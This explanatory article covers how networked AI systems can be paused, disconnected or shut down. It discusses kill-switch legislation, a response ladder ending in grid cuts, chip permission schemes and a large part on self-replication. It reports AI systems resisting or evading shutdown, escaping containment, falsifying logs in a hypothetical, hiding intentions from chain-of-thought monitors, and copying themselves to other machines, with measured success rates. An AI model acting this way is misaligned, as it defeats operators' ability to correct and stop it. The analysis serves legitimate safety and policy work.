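# Switching off a networked AI system, and why disconnection could provoke retaliation

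## What it means to switch off a networked AI system

Advanced AI systems are software, and a program running on one computer stops when that computer stops. But the largest AI systems run on many machines at once and act through accounts on computers that belong to other people, and some services that people depend on may come to rely on these systems. This raises the questions of whether people can reliably shut down or disconnect such a system, and whether it might respond by harming or threatening those who try.

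How hard it is to switch off a networked AI system depends largely on scale. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, said in Hall's Scientific American article *What even is an AI kill switch?* that at a local level "you literally unplug a cable", but that doing the same across the world would be almost impossible. *Kill switch* is the popular name for any prepared means of stopping an AI system quickly, and a bill now before the US Congress would require advanced developers to keep one. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes a range of measures rather than a single switch, from disconnecting one chip to disconnecting an entire data center.

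### What has to stop

A trained AI model is a file of learned numbers called *weights*. The file does nothing on its own. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run it, and each running copy is an *instance*. Many instances can run at once from the same weights.

An instance takes in text or other data and produces output. To turn it into an *agent*, which takes actions with software tools over many steps, developers put a conventional program around the model. The program describes the situation to the model and carries out any action requested in the output. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law might govern the halting of AI, bases much of its argument on this division of labor. When a model "sends" an email, it has only produced a request. The program that holds the email account sends the message, using *credentials*, the passwords and digital keys that other computers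 accept. If a model's output objects to its own shutdown, the objection therefore has no effect until some program acts on it, and people can stop that program by ordinary means.

Suppose a grid company uses an agent to schedule its power plants. Every few minutes the agent reads the demand forecast, decides how much each plant should generate over the next hour, and sends the schedule to the plants through the company's account. It runs in two data centers, east and west, so that a fault in one does not interrupt the service. Each site has its own instances and its own copies of the weights and the program. Perez lists six places where people can halt a running agent, and the table applies them to this agent.

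| Where the halt acts | Effect on the scheduling agent | What carries on | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | It produces no new schedules | Plants follow instructions already issued | The model's provider |
| Links to tools and services | The program loses one way of reaching the plants | The program may retry or find another route | The company deploying the agent |
| The program's server | The program ends on that server | The model, and any copy of the program started elsewhere | The deploying company or a cloud firm |
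| The model's servers | The model answers no requests | The program, with commands already under way | The model's provider |
| The processors | Nothing runs on those chips | Instances on other chips | A chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | One data center goes dark | The other data center | A utility or the data center |

Perez does not claim that the list is complete. OpenAI's test agents, which broke out of their test environment in July 2026, had been passing messages through a shared store of software components, and he counts that channel as another place to intervene. Halting an agent at any of the six places also does not undo what it has already done to the outside world. If the agent ordered a gas plant to start up at 11:55 and the company cuts the power to both data centers at noon, the plant continues to start up.

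### Five ways of stopping

People use "switching off" for at least five operations, and each leaves something different behind.

*Pausing* suspends the work so that it can resume later. The instances stay loaded and the credentials stay valid, but the agent should do nothing until a person lets it continue. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether common agent software actually stops when paused. He examined six open-source frameworks, which are toolkits for building agents, using small test programs with no AI model in them. Five of the six can hold an action for human approval. In all five, the pause held back only the branch of work awaiting approval, while a parallel action in the same step went ahead. The company might pause its agent to review an order that closes a coal plant, and find that the matching order to start a gas plant had gone out during the review. When Khan let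 real models drive the unmodified frameworks, actions went ahead despite the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. In more natural test tasks, the models issued their changes one after another and the flaw did not appear. The figure therefore shows that the flaw can occur with real models, but it is a poor guide to how often it matters in daily use.

*Shutdown* ends the computation. For the scheduling agent, this means ending every instance and copy of the program at both sites, since the western site alone can schedule the whole grid. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between stopping a component and stopping the process it takes part in. Ending one instance ends the process only if the others depend on it or people can interrupt them too. After a complete shutdown, the weights are still on disk and the credentials still work, so anyone with access can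 start the agent again.

*Disconnection* cuts the system's links to networks, accounts or equipment, though its computation may continue. If the company takes both data centers off the network, the agent keeps calculating schedules but cannot send them to the plants, and engineers can study it in that state. But if the company cuts only the line between the two sites, each may treat the other as failed, and both may send the plants conflicting schedules. Engineers call this fault "split brain" in ordinary distributed software.

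*Revoking access* means withdrawing the agent's credentials so that the plants' computers refuse its commands, while leaving the machines and the network alone. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for putting legal limits on agents into software, explains that revoking one credential also invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of any sub-agents. A copy of the agent that presents the old credential is also refused. Revocation doesn't require the agent's cooperation, but a plant will keep accepting commands until it receives notice of the revocation or the credential expires.

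Withdrawing an agent's credential may also leave its identity in place. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that after an operator revokes an agent's session, the agent may still be registered and trusted by other systems. It recommends removing the agent's identity altogether. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) instead recommends recording each agent as registered, active, suspended or retired, so that a retired agent loses its powers but investigators keep the record of what it did.

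*Deleting the weights* is a poor emergency measure, even though it seems the most drastic step. Instances that are already running have the weights in memory and continue until someone ends them. Deletion also reaches only the copies that people know about. The scheduling agent has one at each site, and there may be backups as well as the developer's original. Deletion can prevent a later restart, but it also destroys evidence, since investigators may want to run the model again to find out why it misbehaved. According to Perez, the bill in Congress would require developers to preserve the weights when the government orders a stop.

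### What the operator sees

Suppose the grid company orders a full shutdown at noon. The attempt can turn out in five ways, and more than one can happen at once.

*Compliance* means that the system stops as ordered and takes no further action. The screens show no instances at either site, but the plants keep changing their output for the rest of the hour because they are following the last schedule. A nervous operator may therefore think the system is still active.

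*Resistance* means interfering with the mechanism or people that would stop the system. The stop command might fail, or it might report success while new schedules keep arriving. Ordinary software faults can cause the same symptoms. With no model involved, Khan found cancelled runs whose actions took effect after the framework had reported the cancellation, and other runs that finished after a reported timeout.

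Even an open refusal is ambiguous, because the agent may be right to doubt that the request is authorized. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tests agents by inserting a shutdown request into a task already under way. The reasons agents give for not complying include the priority of the task and doubt about whether the request has proper authority. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had merely changed his display name to match the owner's. An agent that runs a power grid should refuse a request like that, but it will also refuse the company's own order if that order fails the same identity check.

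*Evasion* means continuing by another route or on other machines, before or after the stop. The operator closes the eastern site and sees the number of instances in the west rise, but the company built the second site for this purpose. Standard backup software moves work away from a site that goes down, and it cannot distinguish a deliberate closure from a fire. Likewise, a program that retries a blocked command through a second connection may be doing what its programmers wrote it to do.

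*Retaliation* means harming, or threatening to harm, people because they try to stop the system. *Collateral failure* is damage that follows a shutdown because services relied on the system, without any action by the system. These two are the easiest to confuse and the most important to distinguish. For example, either could take power plants off the grid soon after noon and leave part of a city without power. In retaliation, the agent sends commands that take the plants offline, while in collateral failure the plants reach the end of their schedule and their own safety equipment shuts them down. Unless a threatening message also arrives, operators in the control room see the same alarms in both cases.

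The command records can settle part of the question. If the agent sent no command after noon, and no earlier command was waiting to take effect, the blackout was collateral. If it did send one, it acted, but its motive is still unclear, since the command may have been the second half of a routine operation that began at 11:58. To show that the agent acted *because* of the shutdown, someone would have to know what it would have done without one. Researchers can find that out by running the same test many times with and without a shutdown order, but a grid operator gets only one run. Cutting the power is the bluntest way to stop the agent, and as Perez points out, it can corrupt the logs that investigators would need, which may leave nobody able to tell which of the five outcomes took place.

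### The retaliation claim in five conditions

The claim that an attempt to disconnect an AI system could provoke it to strike back is really several claims together. It holds only if all of the following are true:

1. The stop is slow or incomplete, so that some part of the system can still act after the attempt has begun.
2. The system learns of the attempt in time to do something about it.
3. It prefers continuing to stopping.
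4. It is able to do harm, or to make a believable threat of harm.
5. Harm or threats serve it better than complying, or than moving elsewhere.

For the first of these, time is counted from when people begin to prepare the stop, not from when they press the button, because a system that reads the company's email might learn of the plan days ahead. For the second, expecting a shutdown can have the same effect as knowing about one. In the third, "prefers" means that the system tends to choose actions that keep it running over actions that let it stop. The word does not imply feelings or hostility, and Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a system may prefer continued operation only as a means of finishing some other task.

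Retaliation requires every condition to hold. A scheduling agent cannot respond if it loses both sites and all its credentials in the same second, or if it never learns of the order. If it is indifferent to stopping, it has no reason to respond. An agent that can only suggest schedules to a human dispatcher has much less to threaten with than one that commands the plants directly. The fifth condition gets the least attention in popular versions of the idea, but a system that could quietly continue on other machines might have a good deal to lose by causing a blackout and attracting investigators.

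The claim requires all five conditions to hold, so it can be no more probable than the least probable of them. Its probability is the product of five probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold. For illustration, if each were 50 percent, the product would be 1 in 32, or about 3 percent. The conditions are unlikely to be independent, because a more capable system is more likely to have spread to other machines, to notice preparations against it and to find ways of doing harm. Estimating the five separately and multiplying them would therefore probably give too low a figure. Each condition also needs its own evidence. If a model disables a shutdown script in a laboratory test, that is some evidence about the third condition but almost none about the fifth.

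Early writers made only parts of the claim. In a BBC radio talk, which *Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery* (2012) dates to 15 May 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing supposed that people might keep thinking machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". He assumed the switch would work, but said we should still feel "greatly humbled". Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, doubted that people would use the switch in time. If a machine handles its data faster than we can follow, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". That is close to the first condition, but Wiener's machine does not fight back; he compared it to the sorcerer's apprentice's enchanted broom, which keeps fetching water. Fiction supplied the rest of the claim. In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), based on a 1966 novel by D. F.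 Jones, an American computer in charge of the nuclear arsenal links itself to its Soviet counterpart. When the two governments cut the link, the computers launch missiles, and the governments restore it. In *The Terminator* (1984), the defense computer Skynet attacks because it has come to see all people as a threat, and nobody tries to switch it off first, though the film is often remembered as the same story. The attempt to switch Skynet off first appears in *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), where it responds by firing at Russia so that the Russian counterattack will destroy its enemies at home. In both the Colossus and Skynet stories, people had met the fourth condition themselves, before the machine did anything, by giving it control of the missiles.

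## Stopping a system whose machines are known

The claim that an AI system could strike back assumes that stopping it is slow or incomplete. A fast, complete stop is most likely when people know which machines the system runs on. Even then, someone has to notice the problem, decide to act and get an order to whoever controls the machines. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly cut the system's electricity within the law.

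Their paper, from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, is about loss of control, when human oversight no longer adequately constrains an autonomous AI system. It covers the data centers that run the most advanced American models for users, not the ones where developers train them. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so more sites can do it, and those sites are smaller and less visible.

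### The ladder of responses

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses in six escalating steps. Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly response.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer or deploying company | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntary disconnection and revoking credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The agent holds accounts or credentials that no person knows about |
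| 3 | Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
| 4 | Shutting down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and colocation operators | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are doubtful |
| 6 | Cutting grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

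A *colocation* data center rents space and power to many customers, and an *internet exchange* is a site where separate networks connect. The first three rungs are mostly up to the companies that built or run the system. From the fourth rung on, stopping the system depends on businesses that may know nothing about AI and may never have seen the agent at work.

### From alert to halt

When a developer runs its own model on its own machines, most of the delay can come before the halt itself. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and set a time limit for responding to worrying activity, described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Monitoring software must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting such activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert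 is false, they must pause the run immediately, so up to an hour can pass between detection and the pause.

On 20 September, an internal OpenAI research model found a gap in the filter that kept it off the internet and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and a person ended the run by hand about two and a half hours later. Unless staff had judged the alert to be false, that was about two hours longer than OpenAI's rule allowed. Nothing in TechSpot's account suggests that the model interfered with the shutdown.

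TechSpot reported that by 27 September OpenAI had suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools. The company planned to resume work once it had checked its fixes, partly by trying to break them. It also decided not to resume training the model that had reached the chatbot, and planned to start a new training run instead.

In November OpenAI announced a central halt system for its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that a model's output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes the steps in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the working models. When it finds a serious problem, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. The next time the job requests output from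 the model, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses. The delay arises because that software keeps a temporary copy of the permissions, which may be slightly out of date. OpenAI wants to make the halt immediate.

If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the service returns, a design engineers call *fail-closed*. A model that tends to keep itself running would therefore gain nothing by disabling the halt system, since its own output would stop too.

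The 35 seconds begin only after a person or a program decides to stop the job. In the September incident, a working halt system could have saved most of the two and a half hours, but not the first 18 minutes. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) quotes OpenAI's goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would remove the wait for a person. The stop would then depend on how well the monitoring works. OpenAI's monitors read a model's *chain of thought*, the text in which it works through a problem before acting, and Fortune cites research showing that this text does not always reflect a model's actual motives. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI said the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions there.

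Control Room covers all of OpenAI's research jobs on frontier models, and the company is extending it to other research. OpenAI has separate tools for taking down the models it offers to the public. No system of this kind can stop a copy that is on somebody else's machines and can run without the developer's permission.

### An agent on leased machines

Colgan and colleagues illustrate that problem with an invented case. A mid-sized firm licenses the weights of a frontier model for private use. It *fine-tunes* the model, or trains it further, for commercial cyber operations. The resulting agent runs on capacity the firm leases in a colocation data center. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorized access to a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems, and begins to extract payments disguised as consulting fees.

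The firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong because the agent supplies it with false logs. Revoking credentials does not work because the agent has created more of them under the firm's verified billing account, and nobody has a complete list. The developer cannot shut the model down, since its license governs what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the agent or the hardware.

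Colgan and colleagues argue that a capable system could be behind every one of these failures. It might talk, trick or threaten the people in charge out of stopping it, or feed them false information so that they see no need to. The failures, like the five conditions for retaliation, are therefore not independent, so they are more likely to occur together than they may seem. It is less clear how capable a system would have to be. The paper reports signs that agents in tests may be able to get around monitoring, and that agents have acquired credentials unknown to their operators, but those signs concern only the first two rungs.

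The data center operator is the next party who could stop the agent. The physical work is easy once the operator knows which machines to turn off. Vermeer told Hall that cutting the servers' power or network connection may be enough, and that such local measures could have dealt with the incidents so far. But the operator has a paying customer and may see no sign of trouble in its own building. A court can order it to act, but that takes time. Colgan and colleagues still consider the courts the realistic route when private firms do not act voluntarily. They chose a moderately dangerous system for their example because officials facing a threat to civilization might quickly disregard the legal obstacles.

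Someone has to trace the attacks to these machines before anyone can ask for a court order. Even the agent's owner may find that hard. Hugging Face stopped the July intrusion without knowing its source, and Perez recounts that OpenAI traced it to its own agents only four days later.

If the operator does not act, authorities can try to cut the building's internet connections from outside. Large data centers commonly use several internet carriers so that one broken cable does not take their customers offline. Authorities would have to reach every carrier, because a single missed connection would leave the agent online. Colgan and colleagues consider the legal powers to compel these companies ill-suited to the task, untested, or both.

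A utility can cut a data center's grid power without entering the building, but batteries take over at once, and generators then run for as long as they have fuel. Colgan and colleagues refer to two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. Someone would also have to turn off the generators, which belong to the operator whose refusal or absence was the reason for cutting grid power.

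Colgan and colleagues identify five ways a power shutdown order could fail, including difficulty locating the agent, backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. They call cutting grid power "at best a weak backstop". Their analysis also assumes that the agent cannot quickly set itself up on other machines. If it can, the order would probably come too late.

Vermeer's view that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial" is compatible with all this, because he has in mind a company that controls the servers and wants to stop them. OpenAI's figures suggest that in this case the halt takes seconds and the steps before it take minutes to hours. Colgan and colleagues ask what a government can do when nobody who controls the servers will act. The delay then depends on courts and on the number of companies involved, and no one has yet tried this kind of stop on an AI system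 that was resisting.

An order also has to go to the right party. Feldgoise and colleagues of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology distinguish the level of an intervention from the *intervention owner*, the party with technical control at that level. The owner does not have to be the system's developer. At the network level, the owner can block a single address or disconnect many.

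Whoever issues the order therefore needs to know where the incident comes from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who can carry out that measure and how to contact them. They also need a way to check that it worked. If a criminal misuses a public model through an ordinary account, the developer can restrict that account and leave everyone else connected. In the case of the leased machines, the least disruptive measure is to disconnect the firm's servers. The order should go to the colocation operator, which controls that connection, because the developer could do nothing.

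### Chips that run only with permission

Mark Nitzberg, executive director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall a control that would not depend on the operator. Each data center chip would run only while it received a regular message from the authorities, for example once a minute. To stop the chip, the authorities would stop sending the message. The operator's backup generators would make no difference, because the chip would not run without the message even if it had full power.

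The chip would need a way to recognize a genuine message. The standard method is a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but any chip can check. Each message would also have to expire, or one old message could keep the chip running forever.

Each message permits the chip to run for a set period, which limits how quickly the authorities can stop it. If the period is one minute, the chip may run for up to a minute after the authorities stop sending messages. A shorter period allows a faster stop, but then even a brief network fault would halt legitimate work.

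The authorities also have to know which chips an agent is using to halt it without stopping other work. If they know only that it is somewhere in a large data center, they can only stop the whole site or leave it running. The control system would also concentrate a great deal of power. Anyone who blocked its messages could shut down every chip that relied on them, and anyone who stole the secret key could keep a dangerous AI system running against orders. The control would not work on chips made without it. Nitzberg himself described the AI kill switch as "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality".

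### Who may order a stop

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill now before Congress, would give that power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency. The bill applies to AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It covers companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. The Secretary must revise the definitions of companies and systems within 90 days of the law's passage and every year after that, so these thresholds could change quickly.

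Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from producing output, suspend particular accounts, end all user access and shut the system down. The Secretary must also consider requiring gentler measures for use when there is a credible risk of an incident. A company might slow the system, disable one of its capabilities, or move the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

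The Secretary's own emergency power begins later, once the Secretary has determined that an incident has occurred. The bill recognizes four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down, with no requirement that the system itself be responsible;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
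- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without authorization.

Of these, only the provision on deaths and economic damage requires harm to have already happened, so the government could in principle act on the first clear sign of resistance.

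The bill excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". That could exclude an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and agents that have broken out onto the internet are arguably no longer in one. But it does not define "other structured testing", so a company could argue that its escaped agents were still being tested.

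The Secretary may order any response proportionate to the incident, up to a full shutdown, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company must confirm that it has complied, and the government must verify this by audit, inspection or other forensic review. The company must also notify the system's operators and users as far as practicable. The bill does not specify whether it must do so before or after the halt. Notifying them beforehand could give an agent enough warning to retaliate.

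A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but it must obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and the request is denied if there is no answer. The company also has 60 days to challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington. Fines reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company that barely met the revenue threshold would owe a full year's revenue from the system after 25 days. Small violations and technical defects do not count if the company corrects them within 30 days of discovery.

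The Act would probably not have helped with the leased machines. The mid-sized firm is unlikely to earn $500 million from its agent, so the Act would not cover it. The developer may well be covered, but it has no control over the agent. The Act also requires nothing of data center operators, internet carriers or utilities as such, although the last three rungs of the ladder depend on them. This supports Colgan and colleagues' complaint that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision. However, the Act does address how to stop a model hosted by its own developer, since the developer would have to build and maintain the means to do so.

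Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). It was still in committee in mid-September. By late November Lieu had become chair of the House Democratic caucus, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that he wanted Congress to pass it before the new members take office. Otherwise the bill lapses in January and will have to be reintroduced. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) criticized the effort and traced it to science fiction scenarios.

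California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch. Feldgoise and colleagues list the order alongside the Lieu bill, a Senate bill and a separate House bill from Representative Kean.

Even without such a law, the federal government has already forced a company to withdraw two leading models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to a news report that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. Anthropic disputed the order but obeyed it. It then trained a filter to block a known way around the models' safeguards, and restored access in stages by 1 July.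 The government never published the directive or stated its legal basis.

The episode shows that a government can quickly stop a model when one company hosts it and complies. Such a stop can also be imprecise, since an order about foreigners cut off Americans too. The episode is weak evidence about stopping a dangerous agent, because neither the company nor the models tried to prevent the withdrawal.

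Perez argues that a stop is an institutional practice as much as a device. The law has to settle who may stop a system, what evidence justifies it and whose knowledge counts. Anyone may press the red button on an escalator, because the danger is visible and stopping is generally safe. A chemical plant has to shut down in sequence, and a halt on one railway line affects others. AI agents are harder still to stop, since many companies share control of them and an agent may work around the attempt.

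Perez surveyed forty AI laws and policy documents from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements for stopping a system, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve and when operation may resume. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", but it doesn't specify who may press the button or when.

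He also examined 1,213 reported incidents of harm from AI and found no stop in about 80 percent of them. Where a stop had been possible but absent, the missing element was usually legal or institutional power in cases of informational, economic and societal harm, and usually a technical means in cases involving physical harm or agents. New legal powers alone would therefore have done little in many of the cases closest to this subject. These figures call for some caution because two language models classified the incidents, under a protocol Perez had fixed in advance, and because whether someone could have stopped a past event is partly a matter of judgment.

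Perez proposes a duty to keep the ability to stop an agent at every point where people could halt it, and emergency powers over the infrastructure it runs on. These powers would come closer than the AI Kill Switch Act to covering the leased machines. He also wants safeguards in case a stop fails, and access for regulators and independent evaluators to the evidence that would justify a stop.

### Why a working switch may go unused

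Owners may have good reasons not to use a switch that works. Vermeer told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", even in a simple case where one is trivial to build. Shutting a system down immediately disrupts the company's operations and weakens its competitive position, while the harm this prevents may never become visible. Nitzberg adds that the people in charge may have to decide before they have all the information. Large daily fines would give a company more reason to shut a system down once the government has ordered it, but would do less to make the company act before an order.

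People can hesitate to stop a machine even without a commercial motive to keep it running. Perez describes an accident on 27 February 2026 at a subway station in Somerville, Massachusetts, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button beside them. He died ten days later. The danger was in plain view, and nobody needed permission to press the button. An engineer who sees an ambiguous alert from an AI system has much weaker evidence of danger, and stopping the system may cost the company a lot of money.

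Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that kill switches depend on companies deciding in advance how they will respond. OpenAI made such a decision with its 30-minute rule, which requires a run to stop after an alert unless someone can show that the alert is false.

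## Stopping a system that has spread to other machines

Cutting a site's grid power is the last step on Colgan and colleagues' ladder, but if an AI system has already copied its weights to other sites, the copies there will keep running.

To stop such a system permanently, people have to reach every copy that could restart the rest. This includes stored files as well as running instances, because an agent elsewhere that can read a stored file may start a new instance from it. Other things agents leave behind can also matter, as later agents at OpenAI reused what earlier ones had left.

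### The arithmetic of copies

Suppose a system has *n* copies, and investigators find each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that they find every copy is then *p* to the power *n*. If *p* is 0.99, they have about a 90 percent chance of finding every copy when there are 10, a 37 percent chance when there are 100, and a 1 in 23,000 chance when there are 1,000. To have a 90 percent chance of finding all 100 copies, they would have to find each one with a probability of about 0.999.

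Searches for copies of the same model are unlikely to be independent. The copies probably behave alike, so investigators who find one may learn how to find the others. In the extreme case, investigators find either every copy or none, and their chance of finding them all rises from 37 percent to 99 percent.

But finding one copy can also make the others harder to find, if the first shutdowns warn them and they go quiet or move. Suppose that exactly one of a hundred copies, chosen at random, always escapes. Each copy has a 99 percent chance of being found, yet investigators never find them all. Some copies are also harder to find than others. A copy on a rented cloud server leaves bills and logs, while one on a private machine in an uncooperative country may leave no useful evidence. The average chance of finding a copy can therefore be 99 percent even when one of them is almost impossible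 to find.

The formula also assumes that the number of copies stays fixed. If the remaining copies can make more, investigators have to remove copies faster than new ones appear.

### The Conficker cleanup

Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, have posed this problem for decades. One of the largest, Conficker, began infecting Windows computers in November 2008 and reached millions of them. The infected machines looked for instructions at a changing list of web addresses. In 2009 a coalition of companies and researchers began registering those addresses before the worm's makers could, so that the machines contacted the coalition's servers instead. This technique, called a *sinkhole*, cut the worm off from its makers and gave the defenders a continuous record of where the infections were.

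In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) analyzed these records six years after the sinkhole began. The attackers had long since abandoned the worm, but nearly a million machines were still infected. National centers set up to help people clean their computers had made no visible difference. People removed the worm even more slowly than they replaced computers running Windows XP, which was by then obsolete.

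An AI system would be easier to clean up than Conficker in one respect, because a large model occupies expensive processors that somebody is paying for. A Conficker infection cost the computer's owner so little that it could be ignored for years. The AI system would be harder to clean up in another respect, because an agent that has its own weights can decide what to do next without outside instructions, so a forgotten copy could still act. Conficker depended on such instructions, so the sinkhole made it nearly harmless without removing it.

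### What limits the spread

A copy needs only enough hardware to run the model, not to train it. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), the smallest models ran on a single data center processor, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour. A larger one needed two newer processors, at $5 to $8 an hour in total. Running a hundred copies of one of the smallest models would cost $2,400 to $4,800 a day. A system without money would have to break into machines instead, and only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have suitable processors. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck is probably finding servers that are equipped, reachable and poorly protected.

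The system must also copy its weights to each new machine. The larger model's weights take up about 119 gigabytes, and transferring a file of that size leaves traces, as do the new processes and the sudden load on the processors. Hintze (2026) concludes in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that the size of current large models would make covert spread easy to detect, though better hardware and algorithms may change this. Air and colleagues are less confident, because AI companies move large models between servers every day and the transfer of a stolen copy could look routine.

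Both may be right about different models. Small models are the easiest to hide but are generally less capable, while the most capable models may need specialized equipment that few sites have. This tradeoff protects defenders less each year as small models improve.

Hintze adds that weight files are copied exactly, so the copies have no variation on which natural selection could act. A weakness in one copy would probably exist in all of them. The agents could still change their tactics in response to what they observe, without any change to their weights.

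### Measured self-replication

In experiments from Palisade Research, Air and colleagues tested whether agents could break into another machine and set up a working copy of a model there. They instructed the agents to do so and told them which machine to attack. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests. The Qwen models, which anyone can download, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models could not access their own weights, so they copied the larger Qwen model instead.

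| Model running the agent | Runs refused | Working copies among the other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 0 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 43 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 of 40 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 of 50 | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 42 of 127 | 0 of 85 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 46 of 82 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
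| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 77 of 124 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11 of 59 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

Among the Claude models, nearly all the improvement was in making working copies after the break-in. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs but produced two working copies. Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 runs and produced 29 copies. The newest GPT and Claude models in the test date from early 2026, so current ones probably do better.

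In a separate trial, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India, all without human help. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it there. This single trial shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often it would work. When the researchers tested the second and third links separately with the larger Qwen model, each worked in fewer than one run in ten.

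Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. Air and colleagues compare this with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intrusion, according to the security firm Mandiant. If every copy made another each hour and suitable machines never ran out, one copy would become more than 16 million in a day. A shortage of machines would end this growth much sooner, but investigators who need days to find the first copy could still face many more.

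Each test machine had one simple security flaw and none of the defenses a company would normally add, so the results are better evidence about copying a model than about breaking into real systems. They also show only what agents can do when told to. Air and colleagues report that success on the UK AI Security Institute's own self-replication tests rose from 5 percent to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025, but that the institute saw no spontaneous attempts.

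### Rogue deployments inside AI companies

An AI company's own computers are an obvious place for an unauthorized copy to start, since they already have the weights and the processors to run them. The research organization METR assessed this risk between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, giving METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how they used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) defines a *rogue deployment* as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concludes that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust.

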